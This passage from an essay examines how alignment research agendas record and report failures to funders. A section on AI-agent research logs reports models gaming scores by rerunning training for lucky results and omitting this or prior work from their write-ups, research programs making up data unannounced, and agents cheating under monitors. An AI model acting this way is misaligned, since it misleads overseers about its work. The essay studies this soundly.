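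We don't know whether real teams behave this way. A team with other successes risks little by admitting a failure, while a team with nothing else to show might lose its grant. On the other hand, researchers who have decided to leave an agenda lose little by saying why, as Google DeepMind's team did with sparse autoencoders. If the two publication rates were swapped, a failure report would raise the estimated chance of degeneration to 86%.

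### Silence for other reasons

The example assumes that somebody can recognise a failure when it happens. This isn't possible for an agenda that hasn't been written down properly, whether because of a secrecy policy like MIRI's or because, as at ARC, researchers never got round to writing down many of the key questions. If no team states its aims clearly enough for anyone to tell whether it has failed, both publication rates are zero, and the funder's estimate stays at 50% however many years pass without a report.

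The public record also leaves out recent failures, because reporting them takes time. Franco's team excluded experiments from the year before its study because the researchers running them had not had enough time to analyse and publish the results. In alignment, the delay was about four months at Redwood and three years at MIRI. If the usual delay were three years, a funder could learn nothing from the record about failures during a three-year grant until the grant had ended, even if every failure were eventually reported. Reporting quickly has a drawback too, since Redwood's first report was too optimistic.

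Some of the frankest accounts, such as David Matolcsi's of ARC, come from people who have left the research group. They have less to lose by being blunt, but they may have left because they had lost faith in the work, and their knowledge goes out of date, as Matolcsi's had by 2026. Colleagues who stay know the current state of the work, but their jobs depend on it. Readers can allow for both biases if they have both kinds of account, but usually they don't, because most people who leave a research group write nothing about it. Franco and colleagues had a list of names, so they could avoid this problem by writing to the authors and asking.

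Companies employ many alignment researchers, and they choose which of their failures to publish. DeepMind's posts on sparse autoencoders are unusually open about failures. But a company has commercial reasons not to disclose how it trains its products, including what it tried and dropped, and readers can't tell how much of its research it has published.

Costs are often missing too, or reported in a form that doesn't help. MIRI's estimate of its 2020 spending covered everything it did, so a donor can't use it to work out what the failed directions had cost. Without costs, even a complete list of failures is hard to interpret, because a team that runs more experiments will have more failures to report, however well its agenda is going. A funder could compare two agendas of different sizes only if the 40% and 80% in the example were rates for a given amount of work.

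The hardest gap to see is an agenda that ends without an announcement, often without anyone deciding to end it. One of the social scientists who answered Franco's team wrote, "There was no paper unfortunately. There still may be in future." An alignment agenda can end the same way when a student graduates or a team becomes interested in something else, leaving an optimistic document as its last public record. Retrospectives come from people who cared enough about an agenda to write its history, so a collection of them probably overstates how often researchers explain why they stopped. Somebody could estimate how many agendas ended unannounced by taking an old list, such as one of Arb Research's reviews, and finding out what became of each entry.

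### Logs kept by AI researchers

A person who drops an idea after a few hours of failed work usually leaves no record of it. When an AI agent does the research, its software can save every command, result and line of reasoning, including those from failed attempts. AI models can also read these records quickly. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that it used to make sense to leave failures unpublished, because finding someone else's failure took more effort than repeating it. That reason is weaker now that a model can search thousands of failure reports.

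Lee offers no new data, but warns that many careless failure reports could be worse than the present silence. Lee proposes sorting failures into those where the method was flawed, those where a sound experiment gave a negative result, and those where nobody can tell which happened. MIRI's failed directions belong to the last group, though a log of everything its researchers tried might have narrowed down the cause.

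An agent does not necessarily write up everything in its log. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 graphics processor (GPU) hours each and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for the extra training time it needed, and Fable's method did not help.

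Neither write-up made this clear. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable described the reruns in its log as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training, and never named that method in its write-up. Owen and Bye could correct all this because they had the transcripts, but a reader with only the write-ups would have recorded two or three successes.

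The same thing happens with less capable systems. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source programs that carry out research from first idea to finished paper. The researchers invented a task, sorting rows of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the programs could not have encountered it before. Both programs used test results to decide which experiments to report, favouring those with good test scores even when the training or validation results were weak. They also sometimes made up their own data, or used only part of the data supplied, without saying so in the papers they produced. Neither program trained on the test data, and neither seemed to pick flattering measures on purpose.

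Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor whether a piece of research had such flaws. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, barely better than chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. They recommend that journals require both logs and code. With these, the auditor was still wrong in about one case in four, even though Luo's team had told it what kinds of flaw to look for.

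People can read logs more carefully, but it takes them a long time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's summary, reports that it spent more than a hundred hours on the logs to find out why. The team found that the agents had given up their most ambitious aims within the first day. The agents' own automated reviews had raised many of the objections that the experts later made, and the agents had responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. A reader of the finished paper could take those caveats for honesty about limitations, but the log shows that the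 agent had carried on after being told its direction was poor.

### 1,601 methods

The fullest record of this kind in alignment comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattering the user or lying under pressure, in small language models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time, and received scores from a separate program that held the test questions. In total, they wrote up 1,601 methods.

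Before training began, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method, the reasons for it and the data, but no results. The system then froze the text, so the agent couldn't adjust its reasons to fit the score. A second AI model compared the paper with the code and rejected it if the two differed in any important way. This is a stronger safeguard than most human research groups have, but the papers did not have to contain a prediction that could clearly fail. In the published example, the authors write only that they "expect" the training to carry over to new questions.

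The report includes the failures but explains only a few of them. Charts show every method's score in the order the agents tried them, with crosses marking those that damaged the model's general abilities. One of the explained failures came from a team that trained its model against a single test of resistance to planted instructions. Its best method closed 71% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one on that test, but only 2% on a second test, and it made the model worse on a third (−12%). In a week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring attempt got 48 points against the official winner's 22, but the system rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Both results would be useful to anyone planning similar work. For most of the 1,601 methods, though, the report only plots the score and counts the method in a percentage, so a reader can learn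 that an attempt failed but not what its failure ruled out.

The number is easy to misread. On flattery, 98% of the methods relied on the same basic approach, so even many failures there are little evidence about other approaches. The winner on each problem was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods got scores that differed only by normally distributed noise, the top score would on average be more than two and a half standard deviations above the mean. Chen and colleagues say that this biases the winning scores upwards, but they also tested the leading methods on questions the agents had never worked on, and the top method still beat the untrained model on all ten problems. Another version of the report has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

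The team searched the logs for cheating and confirmed it in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a lucky score, the same trick that Epoch AI found. One agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" but still did it. None of the 39 became a winning method, although one reached the top three. The count covers only cheating that the monitors could detect. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code beforehand and confirmed the cheating afterwards, so it may have missed the same things each time.

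The report is also unusually clear about costs. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors that trained the models. The human researchers who supplied ideas for comparison earned $150 an hour for up to eight hours, or as much as $1,200 for one idea. The report discloses less about Anthropic's work on its own products. In a further experiment, an agent working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 tested over 50 solutions and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which Anthropic had trained itself. The report doesn't say how many attempts Anthropic's staff had made.

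All of this worked because the problems came with tests that could show whether a method had failed. Chen and colleagues name eliciting latent knowledge among the problems that lack such a test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents' research on such problems will contain systematic errors that nobody notices, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. They expect these errors to be harder to spot than human errors, and the growing volume of research to hide connections between them. If two hundred experiments share one mistaken assumption, they can look like two hundred separate pieces of evidence. An agent that trained a reporter for ARC's vault could log every step and answer, and the owner still couldn't tell from the log whether the diamond was there.

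## Do funders get what they need to judge an agenda?

Funders can ask researchers for a plan and a budget before paying, ask afterwards what happened, and hire experts to check the answers, so they don't have to rely on what researchers choose to publish. Some of the facts missing from the public record may therefore be in funders' private files.

### What funders ask for

When the UK AI Security Institute opened its alignment fund in 2025, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave applicants 500 words to describe a problem and how they would solve it, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also listed their five most relevant earlier pieces of work. Assessors asked whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with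 an expert from the fund, and a panel independent of those experts judged the revised proposals.

This procedure gives UK AISI some appraisal data that alignment groups seldom publish. A feasible plan must have "clearly defined objectives, methodology, and expected outcomes", so applicants must write down roughly what they expect before they start. UK AISI pays them monthly for work already done, as long as they report on their milestones. At the end they submit a final report, and UK AISI checks whether they have met all the agreed outcomes.

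Whether a negative result counts as a failure depends on how the funder and the team word those outcomes. A team that finds its lie detector doesn't work has failed to deliver if it agreed to produce a working one, but has completed the job if it agreed to test the detector fairly. The guidance doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also doesn't ask applicants which of their earlier ideas failed, what critics have said or how rival methods have done, or require teams to publish their final reports.

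The projects are short compared with the agendas they belong to. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), recommends 6 to 24 months for most of them, while the obfuscated arguments problem in debate went more than four years without an answer. UK AISI may also not see how an agenda develops after a project ends. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though other academic grants should follow.

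The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and makes many small grants, has been more open about its reasons. According to the fund's *April 2019* (2019), its managers chose 21 grantees by a mixture of independent voting and discussion, and published an explanation of their choices. In the fund's *August 2019* (2019), the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the summary, so donors could read the best case for each grant but not necessarily the other managers' doubts. Habryka explained in *Long-Term Future Fund* that by that November the managers were too busy to write in as much detail. The fund's practice may have changed since then.

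The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several recommenders to judge applications separately and uses software to combine their judgments into a proposed budget. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, one of a series of yearly surveys, lists the fund as a funder of more than a dozen agendas.

It is hard to find public evidence that a retrospective or a negative result has changed any of these funders' decisions. The funders may well read such documents, but an outsider can't tell whether they do from a list of grants. The best-documented decision about an alignment agenda relied on a review the funder organised itself.

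### A hundred hours on MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to pay for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's main work at the time, agent foundations, so hard to assess that it set up a special review.

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly good. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured newer staff, since the grant would pay for more people like them. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four results that were papers or drafts, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student supplied outside reviews. The fifth result, which MIRI asked to keep confidential, concerned logical induction, a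 way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda as a whole. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

They thought most of the papers were technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one reviewer admired a paper that few computer scientists could have written. Together, the papers seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. The advisers mostly doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

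Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on an agenda with less potential than others it might support. It still gave MIRI a $500,000 grant, which MIRI (2016) announced as the largest it had received so far. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its verdict because few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about such problems the longest, tended to be the most favourable. It also wanted to support unusual approaches and reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early, and it took into account the time that MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. It wrote that one could argue for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

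So a poor score for progress cut MIRI's grant to a third of what it might have been. This is close to the split budget that the character Lakatos recommends in Motterlini's dialogue, and it shows how much funders consider besides progress.

In its one dated prediction about the review, MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had much more time for discussion, whether or not its research had made substantial progress. They were mostly unimpressed, but the correct prediction doesn't support MIRI's research, because MIRI expected the same reaction either way. If MIRI was right about that, the reviews hardly measured its progress. Open Philanthropy saw this problem but knew of no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having.

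Open Philanthropy planned a deeper reassessment after two years. To renew the grant, it would probably want a stronger and clearer case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, "and/or new positive impact along some other dimension". MIRI could have failed to meet the first two conditions, but the last was so broad that almost any organisation could meet it.

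After only one year, Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, extending the funding past the planned reassessment. It may have had better evidence by then, since it had planned to revisit logical induction once MIRI wrote it up. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records another $2,652,500 over two years and lists a committee as the grant's investigator. Three months earlier, MIRI had announced that it would keep most new research private. That research was harder to evaluate than the 2016 papers, unless Open Philanthropy saw it in confidence.

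We can't use the failure of MIRI's 2017 to 2020 research directions to judge whether the reviewers were right, because the reviewers assessed an older agenda before that work began. They also called their conclusion about that agenda's relevance to AI safety tentative.

### Twenty-three grants, two years later

Open Philanthropy's reviewers studied one organisation closely, while Nuño Sempere quickly checked many grants to find out how much one person could learn from public sources. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), he searched Google and two internet forums for people who had received money from the fund at least two years earlier, and graded the outcomes. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

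| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. If the six grants with unknown outcomes did too, the figure would be 74%. The uncertainty is greater when measured by money, because those six received more than a third of the funding. The share of funding that went to grants that met expectations could be anywhere from 41% to 76%.

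Sempere was at first inclined to treat silence as failure, but he changed his mind after following up some of the grants and finding work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. A search like his underestimates success in such cases, while unreported failures make the public record look too good. Correcting for both errors requires asking the grantees.

The grades are also rough. Sempere worked mostly alone and tried to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time. Some grants had nothing to do with alignment research, such as one for a community centre in Moscow. Another paid Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. His average audience rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere graded the grant "more successful than expected" but could not tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors.

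He was somewhat disappointed that so few grants had succeeded, but said this may be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few large successes. He was also surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done such a check.

### A yearly list of agendas

A funder can also consult surveys that weren't written for a particular grant. The 2024 shallow review covers dozens of agendas, and the reviewers spent about an hour on each. A typical entry lists the agenda's aim, how the research is supposed to help, the problems it might solve, some of the people involved and roughly how many there are, recent outputs, critiques, funders, and publicly announced funding. The review is partly meant to show funders what others have already funded, though the reviewers say this "proves to be hard".

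Of the 54 entries with a critiques field, 33 (61%) list at least one critique or critic, and the other 21 have "none found" or similar. Some of the 33 are thin. One has only "indirect", and another has a criticism that the group itself sent in.

The review estimates that 17 of the 21 uncriticised agendas occupy ten people or fewer. "None found" could easily mean that nobody has bothered to criticise the work, though a funder might take it as a good sign.

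Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry in its 2025 edition, twice as long as before, with funding from Coefficient Giving. The team searched forum links and academic citations for critiques, found that technical ones were "somewhat rare", and warned that it had probably missed many. It stopped collecting figures for public funding, so readers learn less about costs than they did in 2024.

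The surveys are also designed more to count activity than to judge it. Arb Research's entry for ARC's agenda, *Heuristic explanations*, lists David Matolcsi's long critique of the agenda among the outputs, next to ARC's own progress report. Anyone who measured the agenda by its number of outputs would count the critique in its favor.

Both editions include a "graveyard" of inactive agendas and a separate list of agendas with no public output in the past year. These lists help identify agendas that ended without an announcement, but the 2024 graveyard gives almost no reasons why agendas became inactive.

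### Five agendas, seven kinds of data

The next table shows which of the seven kinds of appraisal data five groups have published about their own work. "Partial" means an outsider can find some of the information but not enough to rely on. The MIRI column covers only the research MIRI began in 2017 and kept private.

| Appraisal data | MIRI's private research | Redwood's injury filter | Wentworth's work on abstraction | DeepMind's sparse autoencoders | ARC's work on ELK |
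|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed claim and original question | Partial | Present | Present | Partial | Present |
| Dated predictions that could fail | Absent | Partial | Present | Absent | Partial |
| Outcome of each prediction or test | Partial | Present | Partial | Present | Partial |
| Changes, and what they newly predict | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial | Present |
| Counterexamples and responses | Absent | Present | Partial | Present | Present |
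| People, time and money | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Rivals on the same task | Absent | Absent | Partial | Present | Partial |

These marks are judgments, and another reader might change several of them. They cover each group's public record, not the quality of its research. Redwood missed its goal but has the most complete column, partly because its project was narrow enough to cover in a few pages. MIRI has the emptiest column because it chose secrecy. All five groups wrote about their setbacks, so an average agenda probably has a worse record.

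Researchers have filled in the rows about aims and counterexamples best. They write mainly for colleagues, who want to know what problem a method was meant to solve and why it failed. Colleagues have little use for the cost of the work, which no group reports in full. The 2024 shallow review lists $1.7 million in publicly announced funding for ARC's theoretical work over two years, but doesn't break it down by project.

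Predictions are scarce because researchers have to write them down before knowing whether anyone will care about the result, whereas they can describe a counterexample after finding it. Wentworth wrote down more predictions than the others.

Comparing an approach with its rivals requires a shared task. Google DeepMind's team could run a linear probe and a sparse autoencoder on the same prompts. ARC can compare its estimates with those from random sampling, but only on networks far simpler than the one guarding the diamond in its thought experiment. Nobody has devised a task for comparing MIRI's and Wentworth's theories of agents.

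Funders could fill in two of the weakest rows from their own files. UK AISI's applicants state their expected outcomes and budgets, which are roughly the predictions and costs missing from the public record. But each funder has this information only about the teams that applied to it, and the application form has no question about rivals.

### Why report a failure?

Lakatos asked scientists to keep an honest public score, and he also told research foundations to refuse money to degenerating programmes. A team that expects its funder to follow this advice has a reason not to keep an honest score.

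Suppose a team thinks it has an 80% chance of renewing a $500,000 grant if it keeps quiet about a failed experiment, and a 50% chance if it reports the failure. Reporting it would then cost the team $150,000 in expected funding (30% of $500,000). A few thousand dollars for writing up the result would be small by comparison.

Now suppose the funder discovers some hidden failures and never renews the grant of a team that hid one. If it discovers a fraction d of them, a silent team's chance of renewal falls to 0.8 × (1 − d). Reporting is the better choice when

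0.5 > 0.8 × (1 − d), or d > 0.375

So the funder would have to discover more than three in every eight hidden failures. These numbers are invented, but they show why a vague threat of being found out may not be enough.

It may be easier to reduce the penalty for reporting failures. A failed test alone doesn't make a programme degenerate in Lakatos's sense. A funder could therefore renew funding for a team that reports a failure and proposes a revised method with a new, testable prediction, and refuse it to a team that explains the failure without predicting anything.

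Redwood's experience suggests that funders don't always punish candour. In 2022 Redwood admitted that its injury project had fallen well short of its aim. It later took up AI control, an agenda that tries to prevent harm even from misaligned models. The 2024 shallow review lists $6.4 million in publicly announced funding under this agenda for 2023–4, from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This is only one case, and Redwood had a promising new idea to offer funders.

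Funders most need honest reports from teams with no new idea, which have the most to lose by writing them. A funder could offer to pay such a team for a few more months while it closes the project and writes up what went wrong. Three extra months on a two-year grant would add 12.5% to its cost, which is cheap if the team would otherwise ask for another two years.

Sempere wrote an assessment of each grantee but shared it only with some of the fund's managers. He worried that a public verdict of failure would hurt people who had taken reasonable risks, and that his own mistakes could do them disproportionate harm. He published the totals and two examples, and asked forum readers what they thought of the trade-off.

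### Making failures safer to report

Funders who paid for write-ups would get outcomes, counterexamples and responses. One per cent of UK AISI's £27 million would provide £4,500 for each of 60 projects. This would encourage teams to write up null results, which most of the social scientists in Franco and colleagues' study never did, but it would not remove the fear of losing a grant. Funders also need to promise the money in advance, because few researchers can afford to work without that promise. One of the first shallow review's writers told donors on Manifund that they had done it unpaid and failed to get retroactive funding.

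Confidential reports to funders take little effort and would suit groups like MIRI that think their results could be dangerous. However, the reader usually decides whether to renew the grant, so secrecy protects a team's reputation but not its income. Other funders and researchers also learn nothing from the reports. It might be better for an independent body to collect them and publish only totals, as Sempere did, to show how often projects of a certain kind fail without naming anyone.

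Confidentiality also makes it harder to compare competing proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes an early round of AI safety grants, to which Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that the round could fund every proposal the review panel thought strongest. Summaries of the winning proposals are public, but Open Philanthropy could not share the rejected ones, so outsiders can't compare the two groups to judge whether the panel chose well.

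Dated milestones would supply the missing predictions, and UK AISI already collects them. But teams may promise only what they are sure to achieve. UK AISI has partly avoided this by making monthly payments depend on a report about the milestones. It could go further by asking teams to state separately what work they promise and what result they expect. For example, a team could promise to test a detector on an unfamiliar model by June and give a 30% chance that the detector will work. The funder would pay for the test whatever the result and publish the forecast next to the outcome.

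Outside reviewers can judge results independently and compare an agenda with its rivals, but their reviews take more time than the other remedies. Dewey spent 100 hours on MIRI. At that rate, reviewing 800 applications would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of one person's working time. It makes more sense to save such reviews for large renewals.

Good reviewers are also scarce, and those who understand an agenda best often have ties to it. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy asked for newer work partly to avoid that conflict of interest. If a funder hired one reviewer who understands the research and another who has no stake in it, and published both opinions, readers could at least see how far they differ.

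### Why not just ask?

A professional grantmaker might find most of this unnecessary, because funders talk to researchers all the time and people will admit things in conversation that they would never publish. Open Philanthropy talked informally with MIRI for years before the 2016 review, and those conversations helped persuade the funder to work on AI risk. UK AISI gives its teams an expert to discuss ideas with throughout the project. Sempere acknowledged that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers sometimes knew more about a grant than they chose to publish. Conversation may even be the only way to understand some agendas, such as the ARC plan that Matolcsi struggled to put in writing.

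This is a good argument against making a funder depend on published documents alone. But even after a hundred hours of study and many conversations, Open Philanthropy was "not confident" that it fully understood MIRI's research. Conversation is also a poor way to keep a record of predictions. A researcher may say in March that an experiment will probably work, then say in October that nobody expected much from it, and sincerely believe both statements. The funder may not remember the first one, but a dated email would record it.

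Funders also don't hear what teams tell other funders privately. UK AISI's fund has at least 16 backers, each of which may score applications by its own criteria. They can't all have private conversations with every team, and small donors have none. Even within a single fund, what a team said privately can be lost when a manager leaves. When Alex Zhu left the Long-Term Future Fund in early 2020, the fund looked for new managers with strong backgrounds in AI safety, partly to make up for his departure. They could read whatever he had written down about the fund's grantees, but not what he had only been told.
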